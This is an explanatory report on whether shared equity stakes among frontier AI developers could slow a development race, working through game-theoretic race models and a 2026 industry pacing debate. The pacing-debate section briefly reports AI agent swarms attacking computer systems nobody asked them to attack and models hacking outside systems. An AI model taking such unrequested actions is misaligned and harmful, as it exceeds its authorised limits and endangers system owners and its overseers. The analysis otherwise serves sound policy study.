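# Cross-ownership and shared financial stakes as brakes on AI development races

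## What are shared financial stakes, and which race are they meant to slow?

A shared financial stake gives a company, or the people who own it, part of what a competitor earns. Such stakes are common in business, but competition authorities tend to be suspicious of them because companies that profit from each other's success have less reason to compete hard. In artificial intelligence, weaker competition might be useful. If AI developers, or the states behind them, owned part of each other's gains, each would lose less if a rival came first, so each might develop AI more carefully.

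A race here is a competition with a prize for finishing first, so each developer gains by moving faster than the group would choose. The competitors are the few companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Behind them, the United States and China are in a second race. The prize is large. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

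### Why competitors cut corners

Corner-cutting means spending less time or money on safety to finish sooner. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain why AI companies might do it even if they would rather not. Most companies have good reason to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators step in, but these incentives look weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex machine learning system any better than they can judge that of aviation software, so a safer system does not reliably sell for more.

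Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A brake failure would have endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car, and a carmaker that does not pay for injuries to people outside the car has too little reason to prevent them. An AI race has a similar problem because part of the danger from one developer's speed falls on others. This part is called the hazard externality.

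Competition adds time pressure because testing takes months, and the company that finishes first can patent or hide its methods, lock in customers, and secure scarce researchers and hardware. Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may not exist. Latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and some business research finds that they often do better. If so, there is not much of a race to slow. But a permanent contest to stay ahead creates the same pressure even without a finish line, especially when the gap between companies is small.

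A small example with invented numbers shows the trap. Two companies, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and there is no accident. If only one cuts corners, it arrives first seven times in eight, but its haste brings a 20 percent chance of an accident that destroys the prize for both. If both cut corners, the odds of winning are even again and the chance of an accident is 40 percent. On average the companies earn:

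| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| A cuts corners | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If B is careful, A earns 70 by cutting corners and 50 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A earns 30 by doing the same and 10 by being careful. A therefore cuts corners either way, and B does too, for the same reason. They earn 30 each instead of the 50 each they would have earned by both being careful.

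The trap depends on an accident being unlikely enough that companies will risk it. If one company's haste carried a 50 percent chance of disaster, cutting corners against a careful rival would earn about 44, and two careful companies would have no reason to change. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion in a much richer model, where a high enough risk of disaster leads two selfish firms to hold back without outside help. Shared stakes matter most when the danger is real but each company would still accept it for a chance to win.

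### Five ways to share a rival's fortunes

Cross-ownership means that one company holds shares in its competitor, as when a café owner buys a fifth of the café across the street. Common ownership means that the same outside investor holds shares in several competitors. For example, a saver whose pension fund owns part of both Coca-Cola and PepsiCo is a common owner. Shares often but not always carry votes. A silent stake is a right to part of a company's profit without a vote on its decisions. Someone who pays for a restaurant's new kitchen in return for a tenth of the profit, but has no say in how it is run, has a silent stake.

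Competitors can also share money without owning stakes in each other. In revenue pooling, they put some or all of their income into one fund and divide it by an agreed rule, as waiters do when they pool tips. In a joint venture, they own and pay for a separate business together. Two neighbouring farms, for example, might build and run a mill together but still compete to sell their flour.

The hope is that shared stakes will slow the AI race by changing what companies stand to lose. A company that owns part of its rival loses less by coming second, because it gets a share of the winner's profit. It also loses more if the rival is harmed, because it bears part of the loss.

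If each company in the table held a silent 40 percent stake in the other, each would earn more by being careful, whatever its rival did. If A cut corners while B was careful, A would keep 60 percent of its own 70 and receive 40 percent of B's 10, for a total of 46. It would have earned 50 by staying careful. If B cut corners, A would earn 34 by being careful and 30 by cutting corners too. With these numbers, the stakes have to be more than one third to have this effect. With stakes of 10 percent, A would earn 64 by cutting corners against a careful B, still well above 50.

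The rival weight (*w*) is a single number for comparing such arrangements. It is the value a decision-maker places on a dollar of a rival's profit relative to a dollar of its own. It is 0 for full rivals and 1 for a merged firm. In the 40 percent swap, each company keeps 60 cents of each dollar of its own profit and gets 40 cents of each dollar of its rival's, so *w* is 40/60, or two thirds.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety: trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for a company that exploits the others' care, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. The swap helps with the third and fourth conditions. It raises the payoff of a careful company with a reckless rival from 10 to 34 and lowers that of a reckless company with a careful rival from 70 to 46,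 while the payoffs of 50 each and 30 each stay the same. The swap doesn't create trust, but it reduces the loss from misplaced trust. Equity is not among the four strategies that Askell and colleagues recommend. The closest is collaboration on shared research and engineering problems, which could take the form of a joint venture.

The worry about shared stakes comes from the same accounting. Suppose the café owner with a fifth of the café opposite raises the price of coffee, and some customers cross the street. The owner now gets back a fifth of the profit on the coffee they buy there, so raising the price costs less than it did before the owner held the stake. This is true even if the two cafés never communicate. If they do reach an understanding, spoken or not, the result is collusion, in which competitors jointly raise prices or hold back output or quality at customers' expense.

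AI developers compete on price and usefulness as well as speed, and a developer with a stake in a rival benefits from the rival's profit whatever its source. A stake large enough to slow the race would probably also weaken competition to lower subscription prices and improve products. Some of the speed is also beneficial. Even the executive who has argued most prominently for slowing down expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

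### The pacing debate of autumn 2026

That executive is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

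Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Training would continue throughout. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

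Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call on September 12, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that OpenAI also agreed to admit embedded evaluators, but that other technology leaders took offense at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

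Other critics asked who would gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Fudenberg and Koh reported a related fear that government intervention would mainly protect the incumbents and their profits. Both objections also apply to shared stakes. A slowdown that companies arrange among themselves may suit whoever is ahead when it starts, and if the companies also own parts of each other, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether they are being cautious or just avoiding competition.

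The US government responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. In the Accord, "super intelligence" refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). President Trump signed an order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). He signed the Accord with Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

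The six companies accepted four layers of control. First, they are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and oversees the fixes. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards, which raises antitrust questions.

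All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks, in Basu's reading, treated the job as done. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report, published the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report is consistent with companies cutting corners on safety, but it does not establish that fear of a rival was the reason.

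The Accord has no rule about speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that it sets no penalties and lets each company put as much computing power as it likes into making its models more capable. Audits can still lower the risk at a given speed. But in Gan's model of competing labs, the Accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. Amodei (2026) returned to the issue in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that includes speed limits intended to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

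Somebody has to monitor and enforce a speed limit on AI development, because it forbids companies to do something that is still profitable. A shared stake makes moving fast less profitable, so in principle a company slows down of its own accord. A stake may also be easier to arrange than a law, or at least it does not have to wait for one. But Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, and shared ownership could meet the same difficulty.

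Whether stakes would work depends on three separate questions. The first is whether a stake changes incentives. It clearly does in the table, but the table assumes that both companies know the odds and that the stakes are large. The second is whether changed incentives change conduct. The café owner may hold a fifth of the café opposite, but if a manager sets the prices and earns a bonus on one café's sales, the stake may not affect prices. AI companies have managers too, and some of them want to be first for reasons that no dividend would offset. The third is whether the change serves the public. Two companies that own enough of each other will take account of each other's losses, but neither bears the losses of customers who pay more or bystanders who suffer an accident. Gan makes the same reservation about perfect coordination between labs, where the pace that is best for all of them together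 can still be wrong for everyone else.

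## How does a stake in a rival weaken the incentive to race?

The two-company table allowed only two speeds, careful and reckless, and assumed that each company gave its rival part of its own profit. Real stakes are usually shares, there are more than two frontier developers, and a company can go a little faster or slower. Working out what a stake does under those conditions means converting its size into a rival weight, then putting that weight into a model of a race.

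### From a shareholding to a rival weight

The usual method comes from Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, and it begins with the shareholders. Someone who owns part of two competitors wants the total value of both holdings to grow. The manager of each company has to please many shareholders, some with wider holdings than others. As Vives (2020), in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*, explains, the method assumes that the manager maximises a weighted average of what the shareholders earn across the whole industry, with more weight on shareholders who have more control. Dividing the weight on a rival's profit by the weight on the company's own profit gives the rival weight:

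w = (control × share in the rival, summed over shareholders) ÷ (control × share in the company, summed over shareholders)

Suppose a founder and a fund each own half of company A and have equal control over it. The fund also owns a tenth of company B, and the founder owns none of it. The numerator is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the denominator is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. So *w* is 0.1, and A's manager counts a dollar of B's profit as ten cents.

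When companies hold shares in each other, the money goes round in a circle. A's worth includes its stake in B, B's worth includes its stake in A, and so on. López and Vives (2016), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, solve this for an industry of *N* identical companies, each with a silent share *s* in every other. Each company is worth the profit of its own business plus *s* times the worth of each rival. Solving those *N* equations together gives

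w = s / [1 − (N − 2)s]

If three companies each own 20 percent of each of the other two, *w* is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Tracing one dollar that A earns confirms this. Outside shareholders own the remaining 60 percent of each company. Once the companies have paid out all the dividends, including those they owe each other, A's outside shareholders have about 67 cents of the dollar, and those of B and C have about 17 cents each, a quarter as much.

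With only two companies, the formula reduces to *w* = *s*, so if each owns 40 percent of the other, the rival weight is 0.4. The 40 percent swap in the earlier table gave a weight of two thirds because each company gave away 40 percent of what its own business earned and kept everything it received from its rival. An ordinary share is also a claim on the dividends a company receives from its rival, so some of the money each company pays out comes back to it. Being careful is worthwhile in that table only if *w* is above one half. To reach that level, each company would have to give away more than one third of its own business's earnings in a profit swap, or own more than half of the other through ordinary shares.

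The effect also depends on who holds the stake and whether it carries votes. Suppose the main shareholder of each of three companies, rather than the company itself, buys 20 percent of the other two. The formulas in López and Vives then give a *w* of 0.33 if the shares carry no votes and 0.64 if every shareholder's control is proportional to the shares held. Votes raise *w* because they let the rivals' owners help choose the manager's priorities.

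Salop and O'Brien's method gives too much influence to a diversified investor when the other shareholders are small, as Vravosinos (2023) points out in *A Nash-in-Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition under common ownership*. Suppose a fund owns 10 percent of each of two companies, and control is proportional to shares. If nine people with 10 percent each own the rest of a company, *w* is 0.1. If 900 people with 0.1 percent each own it, *w* rises to 0.92, although the fund's stakes are the same and 90 percent of the shares still belong to people with no interest in the rival. The formula for silent stakes between companies avoids this problem because it assumes that a controlling shareholder makes the decisions. Whether managers follow their shareholders' wider interests at all is a separate, much disputed empirical question.

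### Enmity in a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of corner-cutting in AI. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster. The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster.

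A team that loses to a safe rival gets a payoff of 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could exceed 1 if teams hated each other so much that they preferred disaster to a rival's safe victory, but leave that case aside.

In the simplest version nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety a little. Its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by µ, a number that measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times *e*, since there is nothing to gain by beating a rival whose AI would have caused a disaster anyway. On the other side, the team might have won in any case, with a chance of one in *n* for *n* teams, and now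 its victory is more dangerous. The two effects balance when

safety = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is whatever is left. With three teams, full enmity and µ = 1, safety is one third and disaster follows in two races out of three.

A profit share slots into this easily. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss one. Their suggestions for reducing enmity are to build trust, share technology, merge into joint projects and agree on common aims. But if a team counts its rival's success at *w* times its own, then 1 − *e* is *w*, and enmity is 1 − *w*. Putting this into their formulas for three teams with µ = 1 gives the following chances of disaster:

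| Rival weight | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 56% | 70% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

In the first of these information settings, the danger disappears once *w* reaches two thirds, which requires stakes of 40 percent in each of two rivals. Stakes reduce the danger least when each team knows only its own ability. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks, and it will keep taking them unless its stakes leave it very little to gain from winning.

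Enmity also has non-financial causes, though. A laboratory head may fear that a rival would misuse powerful AI or hand it to a hostile government, and a share of the rival's profits doesn't offset that fear. If such concerns account for half of a team's aversion to losing, even a full profit share leaves *e* at one half.

The model also has only one round. Teams trade safety for a better chance of arriving first, but the model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to estimate whether a stake would slow a team down by a week or a year.

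### Putting a price on a month

Gan models the timing of a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each pick a constant share of their computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Installed computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, with half of computing power in capability research, the takeoff takes 18 months.

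Going slower lowers the danger by giving safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. It also means more months of exposure to a dangerous model, so delay does not automatically reduce the total risk. Gan combines the two effects in the value of a month, *V*, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. Total hazard is the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole takeoff. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and a *V* of 8 percent means that a month's delay lowers the total by 0.08.

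The three labs compete for commercial leadership, a prize worth half of the industry's total value. They split the other half equally unless there is a catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

Arriving first helps a lab win the prize but does not guarantee it. Gan uses a logit contest, in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by the same factor, whose size depends on a parameter κ (kappa). At κ = 0, every lab has the same chance of winning regardless of when it arrives, while at very large κ, the first to arrive wins. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other then has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

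Now suppose one of the three labs considers arriving a month sooner. Income that comes a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent more to it, at a discount rate *r* of about 3 percent a year. Its better odds of winning the prize are worth another 2.5 percent of its value. Against this gain of 2.75 percent stands the extra danger, but one lab's research creates only a third of the industry's hazard, so its haste adds *V*/3. The lab therefore speeds up as long as *V* is below three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent. In general, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

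V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of the industry's value, here one half. Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. A common rule that sets the same speed for every lab has a much lower hurdle, just *r*, or 0.25 percent a month. When everyone slows down together nobody loses ground in the contest, and the decision takes in the whole of the hazard instead of a third of it.

Gan works this out for two levels of danger, a 75 percent and a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The results for the higher level are:

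| | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power in capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, no hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
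| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1 percent research share.)

The contest and the hazard externality reinforce each other. With both present, the labs' capability research is at 50 percent. It falls to 3.1 percent without the externality, when each lab counts all of the danger it creates, and almost stops without the contest.

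At the lower level of danger, the three racing labs have a hurdle of 1.7 percent a month and a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule cuts that chance to 3.8 percent, with 0.72 percent of computing power going to capability research. That share would be 5.2 percent without the contest and 3.1 percent without the hazard externality, so the externality matters more here. Gan's figures imply a chance of catastrophe of about 10 percent without the contest and 8 percent without the externality. Gan reports results for the two-lab race and for restraint by a single lab only in the 75 percent case.

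That single lab does not achieve much. If one of the three cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06 percent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three. A smaller cut, to 10 percent, lowers the chance only to 68 percent.

More safety research also helps less than one might expect, because labs move faster when doing so is less dangerous. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research instead of 5, the labs would raise capability research to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 percent.

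With four or five labs, each races as fast as Gan's limits allow, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result with a different model, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of companies, every company races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. The paper finds that consolidation helps in some circumstances. Shared stakes are a partial form of consolidation because they move companies part of the way from *w* = 0 to *w* = 1 without a merger.

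Gan identifies one arrangement that reaches the common-rule pace without a speed limit, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each is fully exposed to the danger its own research adds. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Stakes in rivals act on the same two forces, the advantage of getting ahead and each lab's share of the danger, but let labs keep their findings secret.

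### Adding stakes to Gan's race

Gan's model has no stakes in it. The extension that follows is this report's own calculation.

Suppose each of the three labs has a rival weight of *w*. Arriving a month sooner still brings in income earlier, worth 0.25 percent. The better odds in the contest are still worth 2.5 percent, but they come entirely at the rivals' expense, and the lab now minds that. What it gains from the contest, after counting the rivals' losses, is 2.5 × (1 − *w*) percent. The danger also weighs more. A catastrophe would destroy the lab's own value and that of two rivals in which it has an interest, so the lab counts the extra hazard 1 + 2*w* times instead of once. For *N* labs the hurdle becomes

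[Nr + (1 − w)κ(N − 1)π] / [1 + w(N − 1)]

With Gan's numbers, it falls quickly. The chances of catastrophe in the first and last rows below come directly from Gan's results. Those in the other rows are straight-line estimates between the nearest pairs of hurdle and catastrophe probability in the same results.

| Rival weight | Stake in each rival | Left for outside shareholders | Hurdle, % a month | Chance of catastrophe (75% case) | Chance of catastrophe (25% case) |
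|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 8.25 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 82% | 6.25 | about 61% | about 19% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 60% | 4.25 | about 47% | about 14% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 2.25 | about 28% | about 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 6% | 4% |

(The hurdles are for the 75 percent case. In the 25 percent case they fall from 1.7 to about 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.25.)

Stakes of 20 percent would roughly halve the hurdle, to 4.25 percent. That is below the 5.0 percent for a race between two labs, so moderate stakes would lower the hurdle slightly more than removing one of the three competitors would. The takeoff would last about 30 months instead of 18, which is close to Gan's result for the best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year.

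A stake in a rival softens the contest, and it also leads a lab to count its rivals' losses in a catastrophe. At low weights, the second effect is larger. At *w* = 0.25, the softer contest alone would lower the hurdle from 8.25 to about 6.4, while counting the rivals' losses alone would lower it to 5.5. This is a reason to prefer real equity to a promise that the winner will pay the losers something. Such a promise softens the contest, but shares in rivals also give a lab more to lose from its own accidents.

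The first few percentage points of a stake also lower the hurdle the most. Going from zero to 9 percent lowers it by two points. Going from 20 to 33 percent has the same effect, but each lab has to give up much more of itself. At 33 percent, its two competitors own two thirds of it, and at 50 percent there are no outside shareholders left, so the labs have effectively merged.

This result may not fully hold for real companies. The calculation assumes that every lab has the same stake in every other. If one of the three stayed out of this arrangement, its own hurdle would not change, and it could catch up while its rivals waited. The calculation also assumes that managers act in their shareholders' interests and that a stake reduces effort, although in some contests a stake makes the holder try harder.

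The formula also covers only small changes in speed. It finds the point where a lab gains nothing by going slightly faster or slower. That point is an equilibrium only if the value of a month rises with speed around it and no lab would gain from a big jump. Gan searched numerically for such jumps in the published cases, but nobody has done so for the version with stakes. For instance, a fully merged company might prefer to run one lab and idle the other two, but the formula excludes this option because it treats all three labs alike.

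Small stakes are especially likely to fail in faster takeoffs. With a takeoff of nine months instead of 18, the value of a month peaks when labs put 16 percent of their computing power into research and falls beyond that. If κ stays at 0.075, labs then race at the highest speed available. Small stakes might make no difference at that limit, because they can lower the hurdle somewhat without giving any lab a reason to slow down.

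All of the percentages depend on a scenario that Gan describes as illustrative. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 25 percent is another group of forecasters' estimate of the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan set the strength of the contest, κ, by assuming that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research and choosing the value that makes them do so.

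This matters most if the danger is low. When the full-speed risk is under about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality push labs past 50 percent research even without a contest. At a risk of 5 percent, a month of delay at that speed is worth only 0.31 percent, barely above the 0.25 percent at which even a merged company would stop slowing down. Anyone who shares the researchers' median view should therefore expect much less from stakes than the table suggests.

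The calculation could also understate how careful companies would be without any stakes. In Gan's model, labs choose one speed at the start and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. When the danger is in a middle range, two outcomes are stable: both companies race if each expects the other to, or both hold back at the edge of what is safe if each expects the other to do so. Companies in that range may need a reason to trust each other more than they need a share of each other's profits. A stake might supply some of that trust by making betrayal less profitable, but Fudenberg and Koh do not test this. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most advanced models for longer, and a silent stake does not reduce that secrecy.

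### What a merged company would still ignore

At *w* = 1 the labs act as one company, and that company still counts only its own money. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while a catastrophe could kill other people. Less extreme harms also fall on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that produces sexual images of people without their consent. Owning shares in a rival that sells a similar system doesn't shift that harm from the victims to the company. Fudenberg and Koh also leave losses to society out of their companies' decisions, but they point out that companies that considered those losses would find it easier to hold back.

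Slowing down also has drawbacks for customers. Under the common rule in Gan's high-risk case, the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18. During those extra four years or so, labs would have more computing power to serve customers with existing models, but everyone would wait longer for better ones. Someone with a disease that a later model could help cure might have good reason to object. Gan's labs don't account for this person's interests either, because a lab's profit doesn't include what customers gain from AI beyond the price they pay.

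The public's interests could differ widely from the labs', as two hypothetical cases show. In both, a merged company would keep slowing down until another month was worth only 0.25 percent. Suppose first that the rest of the world loses nine dollars in a catastrophe for every dollar the labs lose, and that delay costs it nothing. The public would then want to keep slowing down until another month was worth only 0.025 percent. Suppose instead that the rest of the world loses nothing in a catastrophe but loses nine times as much as the labs from each month of delay. The public would then want to stop at 2.5 percent, close to where the labs would stop with stakes of one third.

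## When would a stake fail to slow a race, or speed it up?

The estimate that 20 percent stakes would roughly halve the pressure to race assumes that every company holds the same stake in every other, that no company stays outside the arrangement, and that each company picks one speed and keeps to it. Economists have studied contests where at least one of these assumptions fails, and in some of them a stake makes companies try harder.

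### When the leader owns part of the runner-up

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays what they bid, but only the highest bidder gets the prize. An AI race is similar because the money a company spends on speed is gone whether or not it wins. Konrad (2005), in *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions*, analyzed such auctions when one contestant holds a silent stake in another.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to company A and 80 to company B, perhaps because A has more customers. Neither can settle on a fixed bid, because the other would beat it by a dollar, so each picks at random from a range. Without shared stakes, A bids anything from 0 to 80 and spends 40 on average. B stays out one time in five and otherwise bids over the same range, so it spends 32 on average.

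Now suppose A owns a quarter of B. If A loses, it gets a quarter of B's prize, or 20, so winning rather than losing is worth only 80 to A. Winning is still worth 80 to B. The contest has become even, so B never stays out, and total spending goes up from 72 to 80. Konrad's method gives these results for stakes of different sizes and directions:

| | A spends | B spends | Total | A's chance of winning |
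|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stakes | 40 | 32 | 72 | 60% |
| A owns 25% of B | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| A owns 40% of B | 29 | 34 | 63 | 43% |
| B owns 25% of A | 28 | 15 | 43 | 73% |
| Each owns 25% of the other | 28 | 19 | 46 | 66% |

With two companies, there is an exact rule for when stakes increase spending. Take each company's own prize and subtract its rival weight times the rival's prize. Call the larger result *H* and the smaller one *L*. Average total spending is then

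(L / 2) × (1 + L / H)

Spending therefore rises when a stake makes the two companies more equal without shrinking the smaller prize much. In this example, total spending increases if A owns any stake in B below about 32 percent. If B owns a stake in A instead, spending always falls, because the stake shrinks the prize that was already smaller. Equal stakes in both directions also reduce spending, since they shrink both prizes and make the contest more lopsided.

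Fu and Lu (2013), in *Competitive effect of cross-shareholdings in all-pay auctions with complete information*, found the same paradox in a general study of two unequal bidders, and also found that the extra effort makes the outcome less efficient. In the table, the chance that the company that values the prize more will win falls from 60 to 50 percent when it owns a quarter of its rival.

The two companies would have no financial reason to arrange such a stake. When A owns a quarter of B, their combined profit falls from 20 to 10, because they spend more and the company that values the prize less wins it more often. But A could have bought the shares as an ordinary investment before B became a serious rival.

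With a third company in the contest, A may drop out. Suppose winning is worth 100 to A, 95 to B and 80 to C, and A owns 45 percent of B. In one equilibrium, A bids nothing and leaves the contest to B and C. B earns 15 on average, and A's share of that is 6.75, more than the 5 it would have earned by competing without a stake. Total spending falls from about 93 to 74, so the race slows down. But A never wins, and C, which would not have competed without the stake, wins 42 percent of the time. If A were also the most careful of the three, the race could be more dangerous despite being slower.

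Konrad, like Fu and Lu, assumes that the companies know exactly what winning is worth to each other. When companies don't know this exactly and each owns a share of the other, the stakes dampen competition, according to *The all-pay auction with cross-shareholdings* (2007). AI companies probably know something about each other's prospects but not everything, so the safer conclusion from these contests is that the main concern is a one-way stake held by the leader.

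### When a softer market makes it better to be first

A stake can also speed up a race by making it more valuable to win. *The dynamics of preemptive and follower investments with overlapping ownership* (Zormpas and Ruble, 2021) models two companies that are each waiting to make a large, irreversible investment in a market that grows unpredictably. Whoever invests first has a monopoly until the other follows.

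Suppose a monopolist would earn 10 a year at today's market size, and two competitors would earn 4 each. When the second company enters, it gains 4 and the first loses 6. With a rival weight of 0.25, the second company subtracts a quarter of that loss from its own gain, so it values entry at 2.5 instead of 4. It therefore waits until the market is 60 percent larger than it would otherwise require.

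A longer monopoly makes being first more attractive, so both companies try to enter earlier. With the growth, discount and volatility figures that Zormpas and Ruble use for illustration, the first investment comes when the market is about 6 percent smaller than it would be without stakes. At a rival weight of two thirds, the second company never enters. The first then invests as soon as a monopolist could break even, when the market is about 12 percent smaller.

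The stake reduces the advantage of being first to 1 − *w* times its former size, because each company now gets something from coming second. In this model, though, a company moves as soon as there is any advantage at all, so the stake does not slow the rush to be first. Only a complete merger removes the advantage. In Gan's model, a lab weighs the advantage against the extra danger, so a smaller advantage does slow it down.

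The result also depends on prices. If stakes soften price competition so much that two competitors earn far more than before, the second company may enter sooner instead of later. Zormpas and Ruble prove that this does not happen in a standard model in which companies compete by choosing how much to produce. In Shelegia and Spiegel's (2024) model of cross-ownership and innovation, a stake changes what an innovation is worth by changing price competition, and it also makes a company count some of the profit its innovation takes from its rival as a loss to itself. Whether customers gain or lose depends on the size of the stakes, how equal they are, and the size and cost of the innovation.

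The frontier AI companies already sell their models, so none of them is waiting outside the market in the way Zormpas and Ruble describe. A company might still delay its next generation of models if it owned part of the company that had just released one. In the calculation based on Gan's race, stakes of 20 percent lower the hurdle from 8.25 to 4.25 percent a month. If softer competition made the labs compete for the industry's entire value instead of half of it, the hurdle would rise back to 8.0 percent. The prize would therefore have to double to cancel nearly all of the benefit, which seems a lot to expect from stakes of that size.

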